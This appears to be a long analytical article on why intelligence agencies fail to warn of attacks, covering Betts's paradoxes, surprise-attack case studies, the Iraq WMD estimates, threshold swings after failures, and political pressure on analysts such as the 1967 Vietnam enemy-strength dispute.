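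Agencies sometimes assign devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. Leaders who know this dissent is compulsory may dismiss it, and then dismiss sincere dissenters too. The exercise may also give a foolish opinion more credit than it deserves. The generalist Betts proposes also risks being dismissed, since someone who argues for an exception in every estimate soon becomes predictable.

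Another remedy is to let several agencies argue their cases before the leader. The political scientist Alexander George, who favoured such a system, wanted the rivals to have roughly equal power, competence and bargaining skill. Betts replied that a government can rarely arrange this. Even if it did, the system would strengthen mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and a non-expert leader would have to choose between experts who disagreed.

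Two crises less than a year apart show how a lesson from one failure can cause another. Before the October 1973 war, officials disregarded warning signs because analysts had played down the chance of war in their finished analyses. Betts notes that in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials went wrong partly because they relied on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analyses. A rule to favor either kind of report would have helped in one crisis and hurt in the other.

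Reorganisation has a similar record. After the 1973 war Israelis proposed six changes, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. Betts matched each proposal to an American counterpart, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. This is good evidence that such arrangements don't guarantee warning, though they may still help, since nobody knows how many failures the United States would have had without them.

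Demands for secrecy also alternate with demands for sharing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Betts observed that the main recommendation after 11 September was to share more information. A decade earlier, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a spy for Moscow, overseers had urged tighter restrictions on information about secret operations.

Betts also lists punishing or rewarding analysts as a mixed blessing. *Book Review* (2008), a discussion of *Enemies of Intelligence* on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes one trade-off. Demanding clear probabilities can lead to mistakes, while concentrating too hard on mistakes produces "mushy" estimates. Vague estimates also let leaders pick whichever parts suit them. Under the threshold rule, a penalty changes when analysts speak and how plainly, but it improves discrimination only if it makes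 them work harder or changes who does the job.

Betts accepted as valid the criticism that military promotion standards had penalised intelligence officers and so encouraged competent people to avoid intelligence work. The individual services had corrected this by the early 1970s, he wrote, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the whole Pentagon, had not. Rewarding people for entering the profession does not push their assessments toward or away from alarm, so his paradoxes give no reason to expect it to cause new errors, as punishment can.

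### Leaders and the tolerance of disaster

Betts argued that the leaders who receive intelligence make most of the crucial mistakes. Analysts make them occasionally, and collectors of raw information seldom do. Leaders have policies to defend and firm ideas about their enemies, and they are short of time. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

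Betts's history of surprise attacks supports him up to a point. Meneses Ciuffardi stresses that the victims in *Surprise Attack* were never completely surprised. In 1940 France did not know how Germany would attack, in 1941 the Soviet Union did not know when, and the Americans did not know where Japan would strike. According to the book, the main problem in the great surprise attacks was that political leaders disbelieved the warnings they had. Copple cites a study by Douglas Borer and two colleagues that goes further. It found that American intelligence had given unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but presidents and defence officials failed to recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. Grabo, however, thought the attack on South Korea had largely surprised the agencies.

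These cases are all attacks that took place, so although they show that leaders often had enough information to worry, they don't show that a sensible leader would have acted on every warning of the same quality.

The attacks of 11 September only partly fit Betts's theory. According to an essay in E-International Relations, Presidents Clinton and Bush knew that Osama bin Laden was dangerous, but Bush's cabinet did not meet to consider a draft policy on al-Qaeda until 4 September 2001. The essay quotes a description of the intelligence system, from the CIA director down to the lowest-paid linguist, as "biased toward sounding the alarm". Yet according to Dujmovic, Betts wrote in 2007 that the main intelligence failure was not collecting enough unambiguous information. If so, a more attentive president might still have lacked the facts needed to stop the hijackers.

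Betts concludes that failure is inevitable, writing in *Enemies of Intelligence* that "the awful truth is that the best of intelligence systems will have big failures." He reasons that evidence is ambiguous, analysts faced with ambiguity hedge, and reforms decay. New procedures take time and money, and busy officials abandon those that bring no visible benefit.

The claim that intelligence failures are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because failures that are inevitable in the long run can still become less frequent. If an agency has a 5% chance of missing the danger in each serious crisis, and the misses are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one miss in 20 crises. Halving the chance of a miss to 2.5% reduces that figure to 40% and, on average, halves the number of failures. Betts allows for this when he says that marginal reforms can make errors less likely.

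Betts therefore asks for tolerance of disaster, meaning that a government should expect an occasional catastrophe even from a good service and should not treat each one as proof of negligence. Dujmovic takes from the book the point that analysts can be "wrong for the right reasons", and that accuracy alone does not determine whether a judgment was sound. If Betts is right about leaders, firing analysts after a failure also usually punishes the wrong people.

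The problem with tolerance is that a negligent agency can use the same argument as an unlucky one. Dujmovic insists that Betts still holds the professionals responsible. He wants them to present unwelcome news in a way that leaders can't ignore, which he calls "grabbing the lapels". But an analyst can do that only a few times. Each time the danger doesn't appear, or seems not to, the next warning becomes less effective, as Elazar discovered.

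### Dahl on attacks that failed

Erik Dahl, a political scientist and retired naval intelligence officer, challenged both the pessimism and the choice of cases. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* he compares failures with successes, which is impossible when studying only disasters. He pairs Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and al-Qaeda's 1998 bombing of two American embassies with a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993. An appendix lists unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to 2012.

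Dahl finds that preventing an attack requires precise intelligence about it and leaders who are willing to act on that intelligence. He concludes that more imagination and better analysis matter less, according to a summary by the terrorism research consortium START. According to a review published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, he thinks the main difficulty with conventional attacks is persuading leaders, while with terrorism a lack of specific information is about as much of a problem as persuading them.

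His argument weakens the paradox of sensitivity, which assumes that an agency can catch more attacks only by reacting to weaker signs. Recruiting an informant or deciphering a code gives the agency stronger signs, so it can both catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. Analysts may also be able to improve their judgment. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) reports that rigorous scoring of doctors' judgments substantially improved medical outcomes, and expects similar benefits for intelligence. But doctors usually learn whether the patient had the disease, while an analyst whose warning led to a mobilisation may never learn whether an attack was planned.

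Betts thought better analysis or collection would bring only marginal gains, because most failures occur among the people who receive intelligence. He also thought that collecting as much as possible was dangerous in its own way, since it could cause a loss of focus and expose ships and other collectors to attack, among other risks. His example was the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968.

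### Wirtz's reassessment

In a 2024 article, the intelligence scholar James Wirtz takes two propositions from Betts, that accurate signals are always present before a major failure and that failures are inevitable, and defends them against Dahl. He argues that good signals before a successful defence don't show that signals were absent before the failures. The signals also weren't always clear when the defence succeeded. At Midway, the American codebreakers had to work out which place the Japanese meant by "AF". Wirtz notes that moving the Japanese map grid one square south and east would have put "AF" over Honolulu.

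Opponents hide their plans and plant false ones, so an analyst who receives an unusually complete account of a planned attack has to consider whether the enemy wanted it found. This limits how well better intelligence collection can separate real dangers from harmless cases, at least against an enemy capable of deception.

Wirtz's best evidence against Dahl is a precise warning that failed. In July 1990 Charles Allen, the American official responsible for warning, issued a memorandum that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of Kuwait. On 26 July he took satellite images of the Iraqi build-up to the National Security Council. Wirtz counts this as fully actionable warning, about eight days before the invasion, yet the administration took no action to prevent it. The case shows that precise intelligence is not enough by itself, but this is compatible with Dahl's theory, which also requires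 receptive leaders.

From such cases Wirtz argues that because signals are always present, they can't explain why some warnings succeed and others fail. In his view, the outcome depends on whether the warning reaches the right people, whether they realise that they are responsible for acting, and whether they act sensibly. His premise is doubtful as stated, because it ignores how much signals differ in quality. Investigators can nearly always find some sign after an attack, but a vague rumour and a decoded operations order both count as signals, and the difference between them may explain a good deal about which warnings succeed. In *The Battle of Midway* (2025), Wirtz again credits the commanders who understood and used the intelligence, but the intelligence may also have been unusually good.

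Wirtz's practical advice is more useful than the dispute over Midway. In *The Key to Intelligence Success*, he tells consumers of intelligence that predictions of a specific event are rare, and that by the time the situation is clear it is generally too late to act. They will usually have to respond to a general warning that an opponent is becoming readier to fight. He suggests modest responses, such as a change in alert levels, extra reconnaissance or a diplomatic message, which may be enough to make the opponent reconsider.

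Cheap responses are worthwhile at a lower probability of attack. If full mobilisation is worthwhile at a 5% chance of attack, a precaution that costs a tenth as much and prevents half as much harm is worthwhile at 1%. Leaders could then act on weaker warnings and would have less reason to resent the analyst when nothing happened. Davis went further and wanted the whole government to be responsible for strategic warning, with policy officials taking part at every step. An official who had helped prepare a warning would find it harder to blame the analyst alone, but might also be reluctant to let the analyst issue one that contradicted official policy.

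## Swings from one error to the other after each failure

The pressures that Betts described are always present, but which one is stronger may change from year to year. Tetlock and Mellers argue that the balance reverses after each failure. When an agency misses a danger and critics attack it, it lowers its threshold for issuing warnings to avoid another miss. It then raises more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To repair that reputation, it raises the threshold again, which makes the next miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern the beta-shift cycle, after "beta", the term for the threshold in signal detection theory.

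Critics accused American intelligence agencies of failing to piece together the evidence they had before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within a few years, critics accused them of the opposite error, inferring too much from the evidence about Iraq's weapons.

### What the swings cost

The bold and cautious forecasters in Tetlock and Mellers's example are equally skilled, but critics have attacked them for different errors. New criticism can push either one toward the opposite approach without improving their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about detecting secret nuclear weapons programs in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. They ask whether holding analysts more strictly to account for results would improve their forecasts or simply change how readily they raise the alarm.

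An agency that keeps changing its threshold does slightly worse than one that leaves it alone. With the same 100 unstable and 100 stable regimes, an agency that spent half its time at the bold forecaster's threshold of 38% and half at the cautious forecaster's 62% would average 67 catches and 33 false alarms. At a constant 50%, it would average 69 catches and 31 false alarms. If it swung between 27% and 73%, it would average only 62 catches and 38 false alarms. Changing the threshold does worse because the agency warns in its nervous years on weaker evidence than it ignores in its cautious years.

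If an agency's warning threshold is too high for the public's good, lowering it after a disaster is an improvement. But even the best threshold produces some misses, so one disaster is weak evidence that the threshold was wrong.

A new failure can also change whether an agency is blamed for the same conduct. After 2001, reformers who wanted agencies to share more information criticised the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a network that many agencies used. The CIA's decision looked wise in 2010, when a soldier copied thousands of confidential documents from SIPRNet and passed them to WikiLeaks.

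Tetlock and Mellers expect agencies that face repeated blame to protect themselves in ways that have little to do with their threshold for raising an alarm. An agency may set up offices that display its commitment to reform but accomplish little else. It may also make its past forecasts harder to check, which gives critics less to attack. If so, the cycle of blame also makes it harder to confirm that agencies swing from one error to the other.

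### Iraq after the surprise of 1991

Iraq's nuclear programme is the obvious test because American agencies first underestimated it and later reported a revival that had not happened. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces both errors. The commission is often called Silberman-Robb after its co-chairmen, the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb.

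In November 1990 the agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing many methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The commission calls this a "humbling discovery" that strongly influenced later assessments.

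The agencies did not begin reporting a revived programme soon after the embarrassment, as would be expected if it had simply lowered their threshold. In 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild in secret but had not yet started. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that work had begun, but could not be certain that it hadn't. International inspectors left in 1998, which gave Iraq a better opportunity, yet at the end of 2000 the agencies still saw no sign of major steps toward rebuilding.

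The agencies did have good reason to change how they read the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks a secret programme is as likely as not, and that the agencies would have an 80% chance of finding firm evidence if one existed. If they find none, the probability falls to about 17%. If the analyst then learns that Iraq is very good at hiding things and lowers the chance of detection to 30%, the same lack of evidence reduces the probability only to about 41%. The estimate is higher because the analyst has learned something true about Iraq, not because the analyst fears blame.

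When a target is good at hiding, finding nothing may make a programme only slightly less likely, but it can't by itself make one more likely. According to the commission, some analysts nevertheless treated contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its weapons, and in effect demanded proof that it had none.

### The aluminium tubes

The agencies' judgment began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as an Iraqi cover story.

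In September 2002, Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment, and received it in October. Most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, found no attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991 and concluded that the aluminium tubes most agencies had cited as evidence of one were for rockets.

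The best evidence for a swing comes from the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates. It later observed that analysts in 2002 had become concerned that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". A January 2003 paper for senior officials also pointed out that the agencies had even less access to information about Iraq's nuclear activities than before the Gulf War, when they had missed important developments.

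Yet fear of repeating the 1991 failure cannot explain why the agencies disagreed. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau knew the same history, but both thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, judging that Iraq was making at most a limited effort. Energy's analysts accepted the wider conclusion on other grounds, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines. The 1991 failure may have made every agency more suspicious of Iraq without determining how each interpreted the tubes.

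The commission says the question about the tubes was largely technical and that the agencies could have answered it correctly with the facts they had. The army's specialists in conventional weapons mistakenly advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The error was therefore at least partly a failure to tell a real threat from a false one. An agency with the same evidence and the same fear of a miss, but better rocket engineers, might have avoided it.

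The fear of blame that affected the evidence was in Iraq. American analysts suspected that the tubes had a nuclear purpose partly because Iraq had ordered them to unusually exact specifications. The Iraq Survey Group learned that a lead engineer in the rocket programme had tightened the specifications because he feared being held responsible for rejected parts. Other engineers had asked for exact specifications so that they would appear to be dealing with the programme's problems.

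### Over-reaction in Britain

In Britain, a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence and reported in July 2004. Its finding is closer to the beta-shift cycle than anything in the American report. The committee detected "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", as quoted in the UK Government's formal response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005). The committee also saw a risk that worst-case estimates, stripped of their caveats, would become the accepted view.

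*Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of the later Iraq Inquiry, quotes another passage from Butler that suggests a second cause. In it, Butler describes how British suspicions grew between 1995 and 1998 and how Iraqi evasion and deception made them worse. Butler saw signs that this had led the Joint Intelligence Committee to make its estimates on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" without always saying so. Iraq's repeated lies to inspectors could have caused such suspicion even without an earlier intelligence failure.

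A worst-case estimate need not mislead if it is labelled as one. The number of missiles Iraq could possibly have hidden should be higher than the number it probably had, and officials are misled when they mistake the first for the second. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee cautioned that its intelligence on Iraq's weapons was patchy, but it put the caution in the body of the assessment and left it out of the key judgments. The British government accepted Butler's criticism and promised that the committee would normally present the most likely case and say clearly when it was describing the worst.

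Butler also examined how the agencies had dealt with Libya, Iran, North Korea and the network of the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan, and judged all four cases to be successes to a greater or lesser extent. These successes don't show whether British analysts had improved or had merely become more willing to raise the alarm. A lower threshold for reporting threats would also help an agency catch real programmes, but it would lead the agency to report some that did not exist. The four successes therefore don't rule out the possibility that British agencies were exaggerating threats in general.

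"Over-reaction" is also hard to establish after the event. Butler's committee could read the files, but its members knew that no weapons had turned up. If the searchers had found a hidden centrifuge plant, the same worst-case assumptions might have looked like a sound response to the earlier failure.

### The dispute over political pressure

Many critics of the war thought that analysts had given the American and British governments the alarming answer those governments wanted, rather than over-correcting for an old mistake. The WMD Commission found no evidence for the critics' view and blamed poor information and poor analysis instead. Every analyst it asked denied that political pressure had led them to alter a judgment.

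Two facts support the commission. The argument over the tubes began about 18 months before Congress requested the estimate, so the CIA did not invent its theory to meet that request. The dissenting agencies also stated their disagreement in the estimate itself, so if they were pressured, it did not silence them.

But the commission relied heavily on what analysts said about their own motives. An analyst who had bent to pressure might not have noticed, or would be reluctant to admit it. The president had appointed the commission and set its task. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission as saying it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments" they received. It could therefore clear the analysts of yielding to pressure without examining whether leaders had exaggerated what the analysts told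 them.

The commission also wanted leaders to push analysts harder, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", and make them explain what they did not know. It insisted that this was different from politicisation, but an analyst who has to answer the same question for the fifth time may find the difference less clear than a president who wants the truth does.

In Britain the argument centred on a dossier about Iraq's weapons that the government published in September 2002 in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes Butler's view that the dossier's judgments "went to (although not beyond) the outer limits" of the available intelligence. The committee had warned about those limits, but the dossier did not make the warnings clear enough. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), Butler found that the spy agencies had exaggerated the threat but that Tony Blair's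 government had not deliberately misled the public. Blair's critics called Butler's report a whitewash.

Butler nevertheless recommended that the committee's next chairman be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in their last job. He evidently thought that hopes of promotion could affect an assessor's judgment, or at least that the public would suspect it.

A third explanation is that analysts who share an assumption can keep making the same mistake, whatever leaders want and whatever happened last time. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that the main judgments on Iraq's weapons had been overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It blamed "groupthink", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). The WMD Commission's account of "Curveball", an Iraqi informant who made up stories about mobile biological weapons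 laboratories, fits this explanation well. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports matched what they already believed.

These explanations can all be partly true. The surprise of 1991 could have created the assumption, which could have made Curveball believable, and leaders who wanted a case for war could have had little reason to question him. The documents contain direct evidence that analysts feared another surprise. The commission found no such evidence of pressure on them, but its limited remit weakens that finding.

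### After the false alarm

If agencies swing from one error to the other, those embarrassed by their false alarm over Iraq should have become slower to warn. Tetlock and Mellers report that conservatives often suspected liberal-leaning analysts of playing down the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, just as liberals suspected conservative-leaning analysts of inflating the threat from Iraq. These suspicions concern analysts' politics and don't show that a false alarm had made analysts cautious. A low estimate of a country's nuclear programme could reflect a higher threshold for warning, political sympathies or good evidence that the programme had slowed.

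Critics on opposite sides complicate the prediction further. Tetlock and Mellers describe one set of critics attacking an agency for false alarms and another attacking it for misses. If both attack at once, the agency has no clear reason to move its threshold either way. The cycle occurs only if one side is louder after each failure and the agency listens to the louder side.

In early 2022, nearly 19 years after the invasion of Iraq, American agencies warned publicly and correctly that Russia would attack Ukraine. Any caution left over from Iraq did not prevent a firm warning. But the agencies had unusually good information, so the warning doesn't show how likely an attack had to seem before they would issue one. If the evidence put the chance at 90%, an agency that would warn at 20% and one that would wait for 70% would both have warned.

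The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 renewed the debate about why intelligence fails, and Israelis have tried to work out how their agencies missed signs of it, according to *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025), an article by a former American intelligence officer. Israel had already suffered one of the most thoroughly studied surprise attacks in history, in 1973. If agencies swing toward alarm after a missed attack, that failure should have made Israel's agencies quicker to warn. But the theory doesn't include an estimate of how long the effect should last, so a second miss 50 years later neither confirms nor refutes it.

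### A cycle or a choice of cases

It is easy to find a swing in a list of failures, even when there is none. If misses and false alarms are equally likely and earlier errors have no influence on later ones, three errors in a row will alternate a quarter of the time, such as a miss, then a false alarm, then another miss. If a historian can choose three errors from a list of five and keep them in order, an alternating set is available in 22 of the 32 possible sequences, or 69%.

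Whether the American record shows a swing also depends on which cases are counted. The underestimate of Iraq in 1991 followed by the overestimate of 2002 looks like one. Including the attacks of 11 September makes the sequence two missed dangers and then a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers themselves pair 11 September with Iraq, although terrorism and nuclear programmes are arguably different subjects. Proponents of the theory need to specify whether a miss on one subject lowers the threshold for alarm on others.

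There is good evidence that fear of repeating one failure contributed to the next in 2002. Analysts worried about this at the time, and a British inquiry with access to the files independently noticed something similar. The evidence for a regular cycle is much weaker. After 1991 the agencies went about ten years without reporting that Iraq had restarted its programme, and they changed their assessment when they misread a specific piece of evidence. The clearest shift in a threshold is among American tornado forecasters after 2012, but their record shows a move in only one direction.

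### Records that could settle the question

Governments have tried several times to measure how often their analysts are right. Riehle describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee checked 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct and three wrong, and could not yet decide on the other eight. But the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950. A tally of written judgments largely leaves out dangers nobody wrote about, so it can make an agency that keeps silent look accurate. The reviewers also admitted they had worded some assessments vaguely enough to allow a wide margin of error.

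The CIA's Office of National Estimates began similar studies in 1955. Its analysts wanted to calculate a "batting average", but Abbot Smith, who later directed the office, tried and concluded that it was impossible. Often nobody could discover what a foreign government had decided. According to *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* (Lowenthal and Marks, 2015), Richard Kerr, a former senior CIA official, later reviewed the history of American analysis and found that the agencies had called events correctly about three times out of four. A single accuracy figure can't reveal a swing, because an agency can replace misses with false alarms and keep the same overall accuracy.

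The Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied come closer to providing the evidence needed to test the cycle. Riehle reports that 5% of the forecasts were false negatives, where analysts wrongly predicted that an event would not happen, and 7% were false positives. Only about 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score. The similar error rates give no sign of a strong lean toward or away from alarm, but a test of the cycle would have to compare these rates before and after a notorious failure.

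Such a test would require an agency to record a probability for every case it reviewed, including those where it gave no warning. Suppose that before a scandal it caught 50% of real dangers and raised an alarm in 16% of harmless cases, and that afterwards it caught 69% of real dangers. Its analysts would need the new false alarm rate to judge whether the agency had become better at telling real dangers from harmless cases or only more willing to warn.

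| After the scandal | Real dangers caught | Harmless cases that set off an alarm | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency only lowered its threshold | 69% | 31% | 1.0, as before |
| The agency improved its judgment | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

Harmless cases are common, so an agency could measure its false alarm rate fairly quickly. With about 60 harmless cases before the scandal and 60 after it, a rise from 16% to 31% would be twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. Real dangers are much rarer, and a few wars or coups could not show reliably whether the agency was catching more of them. Researchers would also have to exclude cases in which the government acted on the warning, since the action might have prevented the danger. To establish a cycle, they would need to choose several scandals before looking at the forecasts, then find that the false alarm rate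 rose after scandals over missed dangers and fell after scandals over false alarms.

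## Leaders' preferences and the careers of those who assess threats

The pressure leaders put on threat assessors depends on the leaders' policies, so it can push toward or away from alarm. A president who wants to buy more missiles benefits from a high estimate of the enemy's forces, while one who claims to be winning a war benefits from a low one.

### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Employees may shade their reports toward a superior's opinion even when the superior wants the truth. The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this habit to the way organisations reward effort. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A boss needs to know some quantity, which an employee can estimate more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can judge the employee's work only by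 how close the two estimates are.

Trying to match the boss's figure does no harm as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. That figure is as likely to be too high as too low, so the employee's best guess at it is their own honest estimate. Once the employee has a hint of the boss's view, their best guess is no longer their honest estimate.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a hostile country has 100 missiles, with a typical error of 10. The manager has a private estimate with a typical error of 20. From a remark in the corridor, the analyst infers that the manager's figure is about 60, and such inferences have a typical error of 10. If all the errors are independent and follow bell curves, an analyst who wants to please the manager by matching that figure should weight each clue to it by the inverse of its squared error. The analyst's own estimate has a squared error of 500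 as a clue, because it differs from the manager's by both people's errors (100 + 400). The remark has a squared error of only 100, so it gets five-sixths of the weight, and the analyst reports 67 missiles. An analyst who cared only about the truth would use the same clues to arrive at about 93. If the remark had suggested 140, the analyst trying to please the manager would have reported 133.

The manager can't easily undo this distortion, whereas a consumer who knows how much an assessor fears misses can correct for that fear, as with the factor k in the earlier formula. A manager who knew the weights could work backward to the analyst's estimate, but doing so would multiply any misreading of the remark by five. The recovered figure would have a typical error of about 51 missiles instead of 10.

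Prendergast showed that incentive pay can lead workers to tell their managers what they want to hear, so a firm may do best to give it up, even though its workers then have less reason to work hard. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for promotion also produces yes-men when the supervisor's opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Tornado forecasters are fairly safe from this pressure, because everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. Analysts who estimate the size of a secret arsenal may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and until then their manager's opinion may be the only standard for judging their work.

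### Being wrong in company

Colleagues' opinions can influence an assessor in much the same way. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed why managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda's (2011) lecture slides, *Reputational Herding*, set out the model's main assumptions. People are either smart or dumb. Smart people see parts of the same truth, so their evidence tends to agree, while dumb people see unrelated noise. Some of the outcome is unpredictable, so even smart people are sometimes wrong.

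Suppose two analysts report in turn on whether war is coming, which is as likely as not. Each has a 50% chance of being smart, and nobody knows who is. Smart analysts all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and dumb ones in effect toss a coin. Their superior assumes that both report sincerely. After the outcome is known, Bayes's rule gives the superior these probabilities that the second analyst is smart:

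| The second analyst was | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

An analyst who is wrong alone looks bad because two smart analysts would never have disagreed. If both are wrong, they may have been misled by evidence that would have fooled anyone. With these figures, the second analyst should repeat the first one's answer unless at least 88% sure it is wrong, but contrary evidence of their own would make them only 50% sure.

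Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article, that herding does not require smart people's evidence to agree, except in degenerate cases. Herding can push assessments either way, depending on who speaks first. It favours silence in an agency whose established view is that no attack is coming, which fits Grabo's account of analysts reluctant to contradict recognised experts. It favours alarm if a senior official has just announced that a danger is grave.

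### When leaders lean on assessors

Neither model explains why a leader would press for a particular answer. Leaders don't have to follow an assessment, or even read it, so Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, asks why they would risk a scandal by trying to change one. He defines politicisation as manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences.

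Rovner argues that leaders need public support from intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy and at least one "critical constituency" opposes it. A critical constituency is a domestic group that can wreck the policy or end the leader's career, such as the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a single-issue movement. If an agency then produces an unwelcome estimate, the leader will look irresolute for changing course or irrational for rejecting it. Persuading the agency to agree avoids both problems. Its support is valuable because it has secret information and a reputation for independence, though he notes that leaders weaken that reputation each time they rely on it.

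Leaders can pressure threat assessors directly, by demanding a different conclusion or appointing managers who will supply one, but often a hint is enough. Rovner quotes Paul O'Neill, a former treasury secretary, as saying that a leader doesn't "have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt".

The theory predicts that pressure will follow a public commitment and will be rare on obscure or uncontroversial subjects. Rovner tested these predictions by comparing pairs of cases, including the Johnson administration's treatment of intelligence on Vietnam in 1964 and 1967.

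In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson asked whether the loss of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours, as the domino theory claimed. The CIA's Board of National Estimates replied that America's position in Asia did not depend on defending South Vietnam. This undercut the case for intervention, but the White House ignored it. Johnson had not yet committed himself to a strategy, and 63% of Americans said in an April poll that they paid little or no attention to Vietnam. In one week that spring, only 100 of the 38,970 letters to the White House were about the war.

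### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

By 1967 Johnson had publicly committed himself to wearing the enemy down. His administration said a "crossover point" was near, after which communist forces would lose fighters faster than they could replace them. That claim depended on how many fighters the enemy had. People in Congress, in Johnson's own party and on the streets now opposed the war.

The American military command in Saigon put the enemy's strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. In May the CIA estimated that it was probably about 500,000. Most of the gap came from part-time militia and political organisers, whom the command did not regard as soldiers. Leaving them out was defensible, since many were barely armed women, children and old men. But Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who pressed hardest for the higher figure, estimated that booby traps laid by part-time irregulars caused a fifth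 of American casualties.

The two sides nearly agreed on an estimate that would list soldiers and militia separately. But on 20 August the deputy commander in Saigon, General Creighton Abrams, objected in a cable reproduced in the CIA's history of the dispute. He wrote that counting the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, and that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". He wanted the estimate to omit the militia.

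In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, Richard Helms, went to Saigon to settle the dispute over enemy strength. He cabled that the command was stonewalling and had in effect received orders to keep the total from exceeding 300,000. According to War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong*, the military would not accept a number above 298,000. A few days later Carver gave way. Helms said afterwards that he did not recall ordering this, but that to him it "didn't mean a damn what particular figures we agreed to". The agencies' November estimate put enemy strength at no more than 248,000, and the CIA did not add the usual footnote recording its dissent.

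The dispute was about more than definitions. Rovner points out that the estimate left the militia out of the enemy's strength but included them in enemy losses. This made the crossover seem much closer. The losses came to 170,000, which was at least 69% of the published strength but would have been 35% of the CIA's last proposed figure of 491,000.

At the end of January 1968 the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a huge campaign across South Vietnam. The CIA history concludes that the agency's estimates had been considerably more accurate than the others, but the CIA was judging its own work.

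James Wirtz, who also defended Betts against Dahl, doubts that this was politicisation. By Rovner's account, Wirtz argues that the CIA's methods were shoddy, that its higher figure was largely wrong, and that a White House bent on manipulation would not have sat through months of conferences. According to a later CIA document, Adams also had many chances to make his case to colleagues and senior officials. Rovner replies that an administration that wanted only a better estimate would have accepted the separate lists, which showed the uncertainty honestly. Rovner's argument is stronger, because the command set its ceiling without regard to the evidence. That also means being heard could do Adams little good.

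No one lost a job over the numbers, but analysts who resisted found the work unpleasant. George Allen, the CIA's representative on a White House group that promoted the war, said intelligence did not support some of the administration's claims. Other members questioned his loyalty. Helms later complained that White House staff had urged the agency to "get on the team".

This dispute left outsiders much more to examine than most agencies' disputes do. Adams made his charges public in Harper's magazine in 1975, and the historian Edwin Moïse notes that a trial in 1984 and 1985 led to the release of a huge amount of information.

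### Team B and Soviet strength

Nine years after the Vietnam dispute, political pressure made an American estimate more alarming. Conservatives accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and ambitions. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as its own analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the most famous panel, Team B, whose members were already known for their dark view of Soviet aims. They concluded that the CIA had concentrated on counting weapons and failed to see that Moscow was seeking superiority. The official estimate that followed was more alarming than earlier ones.

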